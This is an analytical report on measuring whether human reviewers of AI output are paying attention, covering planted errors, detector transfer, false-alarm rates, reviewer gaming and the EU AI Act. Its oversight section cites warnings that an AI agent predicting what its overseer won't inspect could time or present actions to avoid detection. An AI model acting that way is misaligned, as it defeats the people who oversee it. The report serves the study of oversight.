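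Planted errors are much better at exposing a reviewer who has stopped reading altogether than one who reads most outputs and skips a few. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of a certain kind of error would miss five in a row by chance only about once in 3,000 times. Five misses in a row on easy errors are therefore a strong reason to investigate, although the reviewer may have misunderstood the task or had a broken display.

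Organisations can also detect a change in a team sooner than in one person. With 40 reviewers, 80 planted errors (two each) are enough to detect a fall in the group's average detection rate from 80% to 60%, if the errors are comparable. Combining data from many airport screeners can even reveal changes within a session. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an aviation security research centre, describes a study in which detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

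### Keeping planted errors realistic and harmless

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted items instead of looking for errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected threats and judged 34% unrealistic in some way. Some fake bombs appeared to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and some fake guns lay in plain sight on top of a small purse.

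These flaws seem to have inflated scores only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners and estimated the effect of fakes that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. They calculated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted errors in text or code could be easier or harder to recognise than these images. A mistake inserted by hand may differ from the rest in writing style or file date, so the safest source of planted errors is probably real errors the AI system made earlier.

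Organisations also have to decide what to tell reviewers. Duolingo told its proctors nothing beforehand, which kept their behaviour natural. Chen and Howe told their participants about the fake targets because they thought a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. Airport screeners know that the software inserts fakes but not when. This seems fairest for routine use, and complete secrecy would be hard to maintain for long. But some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, which gives them a reason to learn what the fakes look like.

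A planted error must never take effect. Duolingo used completed tests whose results it had already certified, so no test taker could lose a score. Airport software removes the fake threat after the screener responds, and the screener then has to inspect the bag again in case it contains a real one. A hospital that planted a wrong dose in a draft reply would need extremely reliable software to stop the message even if the doctor pressed "send". If doctors missed 20% of 4,000 planted errors and the software failed to block one in 1,000 of those messages, about one dangerous message would reach a patient.

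*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for companies whose AI agents do research and programming. In controlled tests, a company would plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and report the share that both its AI monitors and its human reviewers missed. This would measure the whole process, which is what matters for safety, but not how well the human reviewers were doing, because they may never see a flaw that the AI monitors miss.

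The alternative is to wait for real errors to come to light. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether a person reviewed each AI-generated output, what defects it had, and whether those defects surfaced during review, afterwards or in use. This requires no deception, and the errors are realistic by definition. But the record accumulates slowly. It also omits defects that nobody finds, so it will probably make reviewers look better than they are.

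### From planted errors to a detector

Planted errors cover only a small fraction of the queue, but a detector trained on them could, in principle, use the log to estimate how likely a reviewer was to have missed an error in any of the other outputs. Each planted error supplies one labelled example, which records what the reviewer did before deciding and whether they caught the error. If 50 reviewers each receive 40 planted errors and catch 80% of them, the organisation has 2,000 examples, including 400 misses.

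The detector must not take the reviewer's decision as an input. Every approval of a planted error is a miss, so a model given the decision would score perfectly in training by learning to flag every approval. It would then do the same in the ordinary queue, where most approvals are correct. Anything that follows from a rejection, such as the time spent typing a reason, causes the same problem. The detector can use what the reviewer did before deciding, such as opening the relevant file or running a test.

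Clean items help to check what the detector has learned. If it gives high risk scores to careful reviews of short, correct outputs, it has probably learned to treat quick decisions as risky regardless of what the reviewer was looking at. Analysts should also compare it with a simple rule whose only input is which planted error the reviewer saw. If the detector does no better than that rule, it has learned only which errors are hard to catch.

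The label also depends on what the reviewer's click meant. A doctor might reject a draft with a wrong dose because its tone was cold, and the log would record this as a catch. Ortmann Lee gives a similar example from Duolingo, where proctors had one button for two questions. If the software mistook a hearing aid for headphones, a proctor would click "no" to avoid penalising the test taker, and the system would record that the software had detected nothing resembling headphones. Duolingo separated the two questions. An organisation could similarly ask reviewers to mark the error they found, and count a planted error as caught only if they marked the right place.

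Even a clean label does not show why a reviewer missed a planted error. A detector trained on such labels could therefore help an organisation choose which approvals to check again, but not decide whether the reviewer needs a break or more training.

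## Why does a detector fail on another tool, task or group of people?

A detector trained on planted errors learns from particular reviewers doing particular tasks in one version of a program. An employer will usually want to use it on new staff, other kinds of output or next year's software. A detector transfers if it stays accurate in the new setting. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from tutoring software, where researchers have moved detectors between groups of students, between programs and across 16 years, and checked them against new labels.

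### Other people

In 2014, Ocumpaugh and colleagues tested detectors of students' feelings on urban, suburban and rural schools. Paquette, Li and colleagues report in *Who's learning?* (2020) that detectors trained on one population did not work well on the others, and that rural students stood to get the least accurate predictions. Researchers call this a problem of population validity, meaning that a detector that is accurate for one population may not be accurate for another.

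A detector does not always fail on a new group of people. In *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) divided 69,174 users of one mathematics platform into groups by demographics and by how they typically used the platform. Models trained on one group did about as well on the others, and a model built for a particular group had only a small advantage.

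Both results can be true. Jensen and colleagues also ran simulations with less data, and found that models trained on fewer than 1,500 cases were too unstable to assess for transfer. Classroom observers often collect only a few hundred labels, so some transfer failures in smaller studies may come from unstable models rather than real differences between students.

Their detectors probably also had less accuracy to lose. The weak Algebra Nation detectors described earlier, from *Time to Scale* (Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello, 2019), covered the same students. A detector that uses only broad signals, such as pausing a video, may be equally accurate everywhere partly because its accuracy is always low. A more detailed detector can pick up habits that are informative in one school and misleading in another.

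A detector can be equally accurate within each group and still be unfair. Suppose it treats long pauses as confusion, and reviewers working in a second language pause half a standard deviation longer, whether or not they are confused. The detector could rank moments equally well within each group, so both would have the same AUC. But a threshold that falsely flags 10% of native speakers' unconfused moments would falsely flag about 22% of those of second-language reviewers.

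In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) compared the score distributions and accuracy of detectors for MATHia, a mathematics tutor, across groups of students. They grouped students by how they described themselves when asked "Who am I?" twenty times. The score distributions did not differ enough between groups to cross the researchers' threshold for bias, but accuracy did. The confusion detector had an AUC of 0.72 for boys and 0.62 for girls. For students from one West African country, its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.66 for students who gave other backgrounds.

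The groups were small, though, with 13 boys, 21 girls and 18 West African students. At the average rate of observation, there would be only about nine moments of confusion among 13 boys, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Nasiar and colleagues treat the gaps as reasons to check larger samples, which seems right.

People can also differ in why they use a tool. *Offloading Score* (2026) compares how heavily people relied on an AI coding tool with how well they could answer questions about the system afterwards, and proposes a threshold above which reliance tends to go with poor understanding. The threshold fits the data only after the researchers exclude an outlying 30% of users, some of whom used the tool to build features they did not know how to write. The researchers argue that heavy reliance is often appropriate for people who are learning. Removing people who don't fit a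 trend usually makes the trend look stronger, and an employer would not know in advance which new users belonged to the 30%.

Most published work does not answer these questions. *Who's learning?* surveyed 385 educational data mining papers from 2015 to 2019. About 72% reported at least one demographic fact about the students, but only 15% used demographic data in their analysis.

### Other tools

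The same thinking can look quite different in logs from different interfaces, as Baker, Corbett and colleagues pointed out in early work on tutoring software. Reviewers who accept outputs without reading them might press Tab in one tool and click "approve" in another. In a tool that applies changes unless somebody objects, they would leave no record.

Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, tested four detectors of gaming the system, which means getting through exercises without working them out. The detectors were built for Cognitive Tutor Algebra and applied, unchanged, to two other mathematics tutors.

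One detector was the set of 13 hand-written patterns described earlier. The other three used machine learning on the same building blocks, such as a quick guess or a repeated answer. One looked for new patterns, one mostly counted how often each block occurred, and one combined both methods. The table gives each detector's kappa.

| Detector | Algebra tutor | Sister tutor | ASSISTments, typical segments | ASSISTments, longer segments |
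|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 0.330 | 0.459 | 0.228 | 0.240 |
| Learned patterns | 0.477 | 0.440 | 0.075 | 0.285 |
| Learned counts | 0.332 | 0.345 | 0.124 | 0.156 |
| Patterns and counts combined | 0.457 | 0.430 | 0.121 | 0.246 |

(Two experts labelled the sister tutor's data. These are the results for one of them, and the other's were similar.)

The detectors still performed well on the sister tutor, which ran on the same platform and had similar hints and screens. In ASSISTments, by contrast, students only have to enter the final answer to a problem, and they see the separate steps only after getting it wrong. As a result, 73% of the segments in its log had fewer than three actions, whereas every segment from the algebra tutor had at least five. Detectors that look for sequences of actions therefore had few actions to match, which probably explains why the learned patterns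 did so badly on typical segments and recovered on longer ones. The same expert labelled both the algebra and the ASSISTments data, so a change of labeller can't explain the drop.

In the original tutor, machine learning outperformed the hand-written patterns, but most of that advantage disappeared in ASSISTments. Paquette and colleagues suggest that the machine-learned detector had fitted the original tutor too closely.

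The detectors' rankings survived better than their decisions. On typical ASSISTments segments, the counting detector's AUC was 0.890, slightly higher than the 0.875 it had on the algebra tutor, while its kappa fell from 0.332 to 0.124. It could still rank segments by how likely they were to show gaming, but its cut-off for calling something gaming was wrong for the new tool. (There were only 18 gaming segments in this sample, so these figures are rough.)

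Gaming was also rarer there, at 3.5% of segments compared with 6.8%, which lowers kappa even if the detector is just as good at telling gaming from other behavior. But this effect is too small to explain the whole drop. For a detector that catches half of all gaming and wrongly flags 3% of other segments, the change in frequency would lower kappa from about 0.49 to 0.40.

If a detector's ranking still works on a new review tool, a modest number of labelled cases from that tool may be enough to choose a new cut-off. If the ranking has failed, the organisation needs a new detector.

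### Newer versions of the same tool

Software changes over time, so a detector trained on an old version may fail on a newer one. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (2022), Levin, Baker and colleagues trained gaming detectors on 2005 logs from Cognitive Tutor and tested them on 2021 logs from MATHia, the same product under a new name. They compared a simple decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no rules, with three more flexible methods. The table gives AUCs, and the first two columns come from tests on students whose data the model had not seen.

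| Method | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.333 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.398 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.509 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.716 |

A developer in 2005 who tested all four models on new students would have chosen the random forest, which by 2021 was no better than guessing. XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.333, was worse than guessing. Given one gaming segment and one non-gaming segment, it gave the non-gaming segment the higher score about two times in three. The test included only 31 gaming segments, but chance alone would rarely produce a result that low.

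Levin and colleagues call this "detector rot". They can't say which change caused it, but they have a plausible explanation. The XGBoost model relied heavily on how the tutor classified a student's answer, including whether a mistake was a known misconception or an unrecognised error. Over the years, the tutor's developers added misconceptions to its list, so the same wrong answer could get a different label in 2021. The tutor had also introduced a delay of a few seconds between hints, which makes it harder to click through them quickly. The decision tree used a wider range of features, and the meaning of its most important ones may have changed less.

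With 31 gaming segments, the 95% confidence interval around the tree's 0.716 runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.82, so the tree could have lost a fair amount of accuracy without the test detecting it. One comparison also can't establish that simple methods generally stay accurate longer.

AI tools change much faster than this tutor did. After Claude Code switched to automated checking in August 2026, the mix of requests for approval would have differed from the mix in a detector's July training data, even if the reviewers and their habits were the same.

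### Different rules for idle time

Two organisations can also disagree about how long the same person worked, because a log records when events happened and the analyst has to decide how much of the time between events counts as work.

Suppose two people review a report. Reviewer A's log has gaps of 1, 2, 12, 1 and 14 minutes between events, and Reviewer B's has five gaps of 4 minutes each.

| Rule for gaps longer than 10 minutes | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
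|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 30 min | 20 min |
| Count 10 minutes of each | 24 min | 20 min |
| Replace each with the person's average shorter gap | 6.7 min | 20 min |
| Leave them out | 4 min | 20 min |

Depending on the rule, Reviewer A worked either 50% longer than Reviewer B or only a fifth as long. The first row is right if A spent the long gaps reading a printed copy, and the last row is closer if A was at lunch. A detector trained under one rule and used under another would receive different numbers for identical behaviour.

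Researchers who study online courses often use estimates of time on task in models that predict how much students learn, but *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?* (Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues, 2015) points out that they rarely describe how they made the estimates. Without that description, another team can't tell whether a detector failed because the students were different or because time on task was estimated differently.

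Analysts can replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical model. *Time-on-Task Estimation with Log-Normal Mixture Model* (Rushkin, 2018) presents a method that estimates time on task from timestamps alone while allowing for differences between users, and tests it on a large sample from Harvard's online courses. A mixture model treats the gaps as a blend of overlapping groups, such as short gaps during work and long ones during breaks, and estimates which group each gap probably belongs to. This is less arbitrary than one cut-off for everybody, but it still uses only the length of each gap, so it could easily classify a careful 12-minute read as a break.

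### The same pause in different tasks

Pauses went with caught errors in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but with overreliance in the survival quiz by Liu and colleagues.

Part of the difference comes from how each study measured inactivity. The coding study counted time without typing as a pause, even if the participant was scrolling or moving the cursor. The quiz study counted someone as idle after three seconds without any action, and mouse movements counted as actions. A participant who scrolled slowly through an answer for a minute would be pausing in the coding study but active in the quiz study.

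In both tasks, a pause may have meant that the person had noticed a problem, but only the programmers had a good way to resolve it. They could reread the requirements and run a test that exposed the defect. The quiz relied on participants' own knowledge, and those who hesitated took their doubts to a chatbot instructed to defend its wrong ranking.

The timing of pauses also matters. In Liu and colleagues' other two tasks, pauses while reading the task page were associated with lower overreliance. In the trip task, the pauses typically came about 16 seconds in, before the chatbot had given people an answer to question, whereas in the quiz they came just before people questioned an answer. A feature such as "total idle time" would add both kinds of pause together.

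A rule for pauses therefore needs to include what was on the screen, whether the person had already seen the AI's answer, and what they did next. Even that may not be enough. One quiz participant with low overreliance asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and then ranked the items independently, while others asked it for the ranking. Both approaches would appear in the log as a pause, some typing and a message.

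Reviewers' expectations can also change how long they spend. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes how developers read code with and without a label saying a language model wrote it. Those who trusted AI more read both kinds in much the same order but spent longer on the labelled code, which they expected to have fewer logical errors and more quality problems. One developer who trusted AI less also spent about two minutes on a labelled segment, but was looking for logical errors. If an employer started labelling AI-written code, review times could rise without reviewers getting better at finding the most important errors.

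### When a signal reverses within a person

A detector can fail on the very people who supplied its training data. In this invented example, two reviewers each receive ten outputs with planted errors:

| | Errors caught | Mean time when caught | Errors missed | Mean time when missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 | 30 s | 2 | 20 s |
| Reviewer B | 2 | 90 s | 8 | 70 s |
| Both together | 10 | 42 s | 10 | 60 s |

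Each reviewer took longer when they caught an error. But in the combined data, the reviews that missed an error took longer, because B is slower and less accurate than A. A detector trained on the combined data would learn that long reviews are risky. It would rate B's 90-second reviews, which caught errors, as riskier than B's 70-second reviews, which missed them.

The gaze data in the Python experiment may be a real example of this reversal. After Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task duration, task order and repeated measurements, people were still more likely to catch the defect when they looked at more points per minute than usual, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

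Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also related to their behavior only within a person. People tended to rate themselves as more thorough than usual when they spent longer or ran the code more often than was usual for them. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not reliably spend longer or run more checks than those who gave themselves low ratings.

### Comparing reviewers with themselves

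The obvious remedy is a personal baseline, which compares each review with the same person's usual behaviour. Reviewer A averages 28 seconds per review and Reviewer B averages 74. A takes 2 seconds longer than average when catching an error and 8 seconds less when missing one, while B takes 16 seconds longer and 4 seconds less. Relative to their own averages, both reviewers are slower when they catch an error and faster when they miss one, and the combined data now show the same pattern.

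But the baseline also hides the most important fact in the table, which is that B misses 80% of the errors. A personal baseline can show when someone departs from their usual behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is any good, so someone who has never read the outputs will look normal. An organisation still needs each reviewer's hit rate, or a minimum plausible review time, alongside the baseline.

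A baseline for timing doesn't need much data. The analyst can start a new reviewer at the group average and move towards their own average as reviews accumulate:

baseline = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of reviews so far, and k is the variance of one reviewer's times divided by the variance between reviewers' averages. If the standard deviation of a typical reviewer's times is 30 seconds and the standard deviation of different reviewers' averages is 15 seconds, k is 900 / 225, or 4. The reviewer's own data then get half the weight after 4 reviews and 90% after 36. The analyst would need a separate baseline for each kind of output, and a new one after any major change to the software.

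It takes much more data to learn what a departure from the baseline means for one person, because the data must include errors the reviewer missed as well as errors they caught. If a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, collecting 20 misses takes about 100 planted errors. With one planted error in every 50 outputs, the reviewer would have to check 5,000 outputs, which takes 50 working days at 100 a day. Most organisations would have to assume that a departure means roughly the same thing for everyone, and test that assumption on people who were not in the training data.

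### Testing a claim of transfer

An analyst can test transfer by holding data out of training, but the held-out data have to match the claim.

| Claim | Data to hold out |
|---|---|
| It works on new reviewers | Every record from some reviewers |
| It works on new tasks | Every review of some kinds of output |
| It works on new tools | Every record from one tool |
| It will keep working | Every record after a certain date |

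Splitting reviews at random doesn't test whether a detector works on new people, tasks or tools, because the same ones appear in both the training and test data. The detector can then score well by recognising a particular person's habits or a particularly hard output. Holding out only one of these at a time can also overstate performance. When a new employee starts on a new tool, the training data covers neither, so the fairest test holds out that tool and that group of people together.

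The analyst should also set the cut-off before looking at the held-out data. Otherwise the test will not reveal the problem found with the gaming detectors in ASSISTments, whose rankings were still accurate even though their cut-offs no longer worked. The analyst should report accuracy separately for each group of people, since a detector can have good average accuracy and still barely work for some groups.

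No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a detector of poor review on one AI tool and tested it, unchanged, on another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, lists the testing of measures across domains as a research gap. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their three tasks, so they did not test whether a pattern from one task would predict overreliance in another. The CUPS study of Copilot users tested its model on people left out of training, but they all used the same tool. The published evidence does not support the claim that a detector of disengaged reviewers works across AI tools.

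Testing whether a detector works on a new tool is hard mainly because a company uses few tools. With two tools, it can run only two such tests, training on one tool and testing on the other, even if it has thousands of reviews. Each test also needs enough missed errors. Levin and colleagues' test had 31 gaming segments, which left a margin of error of about 0.1 on either side of the AUC. Roughly halving that margin would take around 120 missed errors, so the company would have to plant 600 errors if reviewers catch 80% of them. At one planted error in every 50 outputs, reviewers would have to check 30,000 outputs on the new tool. Fifty people reviewing 100 outputs a day each could do that in six working days, but five people would need 60, and the tool might well have changed by then.

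## When is an inference about a reviewer sound enough to act on?

Even if a detector stays accurate on new people and new tools, most of its alarms can be wrong when the state it looks for is rare. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 reviews were disengaged. The detector flagged 80% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly left 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity), yet only 40 of its 230 alarms (17%) were right.

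In general, if p is the share of reviews that are disengaged:

share of alarms that are right = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The table keeps sensitivity at 80% and changes the other two numbers.

| Share of reviews that are disengaged | Specificity 80% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 81% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

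The first column is already generous, because the log-based detectors of boredom and confusion in learners were mostly less accurate than this.

### What a 17% chance can justify

An alarm from this detector still raises the chance of a disengaged review from 5% to 17%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1%. Whether that is enough to act on depends mostly on what happens to the reviewers flagged in the 190 false alarms.

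If each prompt to look again takes 20 seconds, the false alarms use up only about an hour per 1,000 reviews. The bigger risk is that reviewers who get nearly five needless prompts for every useful one will learn to dismiss them without reading. They would probably keep reading the prompts for longer if each one named something they could check, such as a file they had not opened.

Sending flagged outputs to a second reader also works, but the gain over rechecking outputs at random is modest. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, that engaged reviewers catch 80% of these errors, and that disengaged reviewers catch none. In 10,000 reviews, the disengaged reviewers let through 25 errors and the engaged ones let through 95. A second reader who rechecks the 2,300 flagged reviews will see 39 of those 120 errors and, catching 80% of them, stop about 31. Rechecking 2,300 reviews chosen at random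 would stop about 22. Both figures are optimistic, because an error that fooled one careful person is more likely to fool another. Most of the missed errors in this example got past engaged reviewers, so even a perfect detector of disengagement would not flag them.

Trends across a team are a better use of a weak detector. This one flags 20% of engaged reviews and 80% of disengaged ones, so an analyst can work backwards from the overall flag rate:

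share disengaged = (flag rate − 0.20) / 0.60

If a team's flag rate rises from 23% to 29%, the estimate rises from 5% to 15%. With 5,000 reviews a month, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about two points between months. But a software update that raised the false alarm rate from 20% to 26% would produce the same rise even if the reviewers hadn't changed, and detectors sometimes lose accuracy in this way. The trend is a good reason to plant errors and see whether the team is catching fewer of them.

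A single alarm is too weak a basis for decisions about discipline or pay. An employer who issued a warning for each alarm would be wrong about five times in six. Waiting for repeated alarms would help more if the detector's mistakes were independent, in which case three alarms during one continuous lapse would raise the probability of disengagement to 77%. But they are not independent, because someone who reads unusually fast will set off the detector repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

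An employer who wants to discipline a reviewer needs evidence about the review itself, such as a complete log showing that the reviewer approved hundreds of files without opening them. Even then, the employer has to ask the reviewer for an explanation, since they may have read the files elsewhere or followed a process the company designed.

### Interrupting readers whose minds have wandered

Researchers have tested automatic responses to inattention mainly on people reading to learn. In *Zone out no more*, software inferred mind wandering from eye movements while 104 people read instructional texts. When it detected a lapse, it asked a question about the text and encouraged the person to reread if necessary.

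Each person in the comparison group was "yoked" to a partner in the first group and got interruptions at the same points as that partner, whether or not their own mind had wandered. This design separates the effect of good timing from the effect of being interrupted at all. The results suggested that well-timed interruptions restored some of the comprehension people had lost through mind wandering.

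Mills and Gregg worked on a similar system, which asked readers to explain the text in their own words and reread parts of it. Readers whose interruptions followed their own lapses showed no clear advantage over a yoked group immediately after reading, but a week later they did better on both comprehension tests, by 0.35 and 0.31 standard deviations. For the larger difference, a randomly chosen reader from that group would outscore one from the yoked group about 60% of the time.

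These results are encouraging because the timing of the interruptions helped even though the detectors were imperfect. The case for using the detectors on reviewers is weaker. A reviewer has to catch an error before the output goes out, so remembering the document better next week is of little use. The systems also relied on eye trackers, which record much more than a log of approvals does. And both groups were interrupted, so the yoked comparison can't show whether the interruptions were worth the time they took.

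The form of the response also matters. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues tried gaze-based detection in real classrooms and designed the responses with students and teachers. One response addressed the student by name. Professionals checking medical letters might find that patronising, so an employer should involve them in the design too.

### Software that watches for failing oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who warned about approval fatigue in people supervising AI agents, also propose monitoring the quality of their supervision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for several patterns in the log:

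- Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise when the agent's actions become more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often as time passes or as the work gets harder.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Planted errors would supplement these patterns, and a reviewer who missed one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. "Guardian agents", AI systems that monitor the interaction between a person and an agent, could alert or help someone whose oversight seemed to be getting worse.

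This proposal comes from a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested whether it reduces missed errors. Falling review times with a nearly constant approval rate would have flagged the English breast screeners, even though their cancer detection did not fall significantly. Spending no longer on hard outputs than on easy ones is a more promising sign, because attentive readers slow down for difficult text. Falling disagreement could just mean that the agent has improved.

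Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an agent could adapt its communication to the user's behaviour, for example to avoid overloading a tired person. In the same paper, they warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could time or present its actions to avoid detection. These ideas conflict because a live estimate of the reviewer's attention would also show the agent when review was weakest. The safer design therefore keeps that estimate from the agent under review.

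A tired reviewer's approvals can also distort training. If a developer treats them as evidence of good work, they can teach the agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want to check whether an agent's style shifts when its users show signs of fatigue. This is a good use of uncertain data about reviewers, because the check is on the agent and nobody's job depends on the result.

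Several of their other suggestions don't require a detector. An employer can schedule breaks, rotate tasks and remove targets that reward approving many outputs. These changes help all reviewers, including disengaged ones whom a detector would miss.

### When reviewers know how the score works

Mitchell and colleagues note that behavioural monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, if the software flags anyone who spends less than 18 seconds on a 180-word output, a disengaged reviewer can avoid being flagged without reading the output, by opening it, looking at a phone for 18 seconds and pressing "approve".

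When reviewers learn to evade the detector, it misses more cases and its remaining alarms become less reliable. Suppose most disengaged reviewers do this, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 80% to 20% while its false alarm rate stays at 20%. In 1,000 reviews, 50 of them disengaged, it now flags 10 disengaged reviews and 190 engaged ones. Only 5% of its alarms are right, no better than choosing reviews at random. The people it still flags are disproportionately honest reviewers who never thought about the rule.

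Office monitoring has already produced this kind of behaviour. Employees who know that software counts their activity can buy a "mouse jiggler", which moves the cursor so that the computer appears to be in use. Research on electronic monitoring at work tends to find somewhat higher stress and little or no average improvement in performance. The effects vary with how employers use the data, and people generally respond better to monitoring they see as help with their work than to monitoring they see as a threat.

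Scoring can also penalise behaviour that an employer wants. If software treats long pauses and repeated questions as signs of confusion, a reviewer who wants a good score has a reason to stop asking questions. Debby Day described a similar problem with time records at Cigna.

Some measures are easier to fake than others. Waiting takes no effort, and running an irrelevant test takes very little. Catching planted errors without flagging clean outputs is much harder to fake, because the reviewer has to distinguish the two. Even this measure would gradually become less reliable if the stakes were high, because reviewers could warn each other about the planted errors.

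### Reviewers who type, read or work differently

Detectors based on typing or timing rely on people using a computer in roughly the same way, and many people don't. Someone with a tremor or arthritis may hold keys longer and correct more slips. Dictation enters whole phrases at once with no key-hold times, so it can look like pasted text in the log. A blind reviewer using a screen reader may never scroll or move the cursor, and may listen to an output faster than most people can read it.

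Language and equipment also affect the logs. A person typing Chinese usually presses several keys and then picks a character from a list. Someone working in a second language may pause to find a word. On a remote desktop, a slow connection can delay keystrokes and deliver them in bursts, which a detector might misclassify as hesitation followed by copying.

In a hypothetical team, one reviewer uses a screen reader and is never disengaged, but the detector flags 40% of their reviews. A colleague is disengaged in 20% of reviews, and for this person the detector has its stated 80% sensitivity and specificity. After 100 reviews each, the first reviewer has about 40 flags and the second has about 32. A manager who ranked them by flags would wrongly single out the first.

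Comparing reviewers with their own past behaviour helps when a reviewer's difference from others is stable, but it fails when a condition varies from day to day, or when someone changes keyboard or starts using dictation. An employee might also have to disclose a disability they had kept private to explain a flag.

An employer could reduce these problems by leaving out typing rhythm and checking how often the detector falsely flags people who use assistive technology. That check is hard because a company may employ only two or three such reviewers. Planted errors are fairer, as long as every reviewer can perceive them with their own equipment. A blind reviewer would miss a wrong number in an unlabelled image if their software couldn't read it, however closely they were paying attention.

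### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties for high-risk systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission publishes the amended text on pages titled *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

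Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months in most cases. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, employers have a softer duty to support the AI literacy of their staff, but don't have to guarantee any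 particular level.

Neither article requires an employer to measure whether overseers are paying attention, so an employer could meet the training and staffing requirements and still have reviewers who approve everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises a related gap, arguing that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address the design and working context that cause automation bias. Many of the reviews discussed here also fall outside these duties, because approving an ordinary code change is not on the list of high-risk uses.

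A reviewer detector could itself be high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The high-risk list in the EU's *AI Act Documents* includes AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), summarising draft guidance from the Commission, reports that routine, low-impact tools can fall outside this category, but systems that profile people cannot use the Act's exemption. From December 2027, an employer that uses AI to score individual reviewers should therefore expect to need competent human oversight of the detector as well.

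### Keystrokes, boredom and fatigue

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics. The Commission counts the way a person types as biometric, but not the text they write. It also follows the Act in treating fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

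Applied to reviewers, this gives some odd results:

| What the software infers | From what | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Key-hold times and key gaps | Prohibited, with a narrow safety exception |
| Fatigue | Key-hold times and key gaps | Outside the ban |
| Frustration | The wording of messages to an agent | Outside the ban |
| Confusion | Typing rhythm | Uncertain, and risky for the employer |
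| That nobody opened the file | Log of opened files | Outside the ban |

The first two rows can involve the same keystrokes, since researchers have used typing speed to study both fatigue and boredom. A tool that an employer calls a fatigue detector may also be measuring boredom if slow typing on dull afternoons sets it off. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also notes that fatigue is hard to distinguish from emotion. Renaming the output won't necessarily help, since the Commission warns against calling an emotion an attitude to avoid the ban.

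It is less clear whether confusion and inattention count as emotions. The Commission lists neither among its examples, but it says that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. An employer that inferred a reviewer's "engagement" from typing rhythm would take a considerable legal risk. Checking whether the reviewer opened the file is safer because it doesn't involve inferring a feeling.

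Even the biometric requirement is open to dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data as biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. The Commission applies the AI Act's broader definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14, the Act's definition should be read in light of the GDPR's. If a court agreed, a typing-based boredom detector that couldn't identify anyone might fall outside the ban. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

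### Data protection limits on monitoring staff

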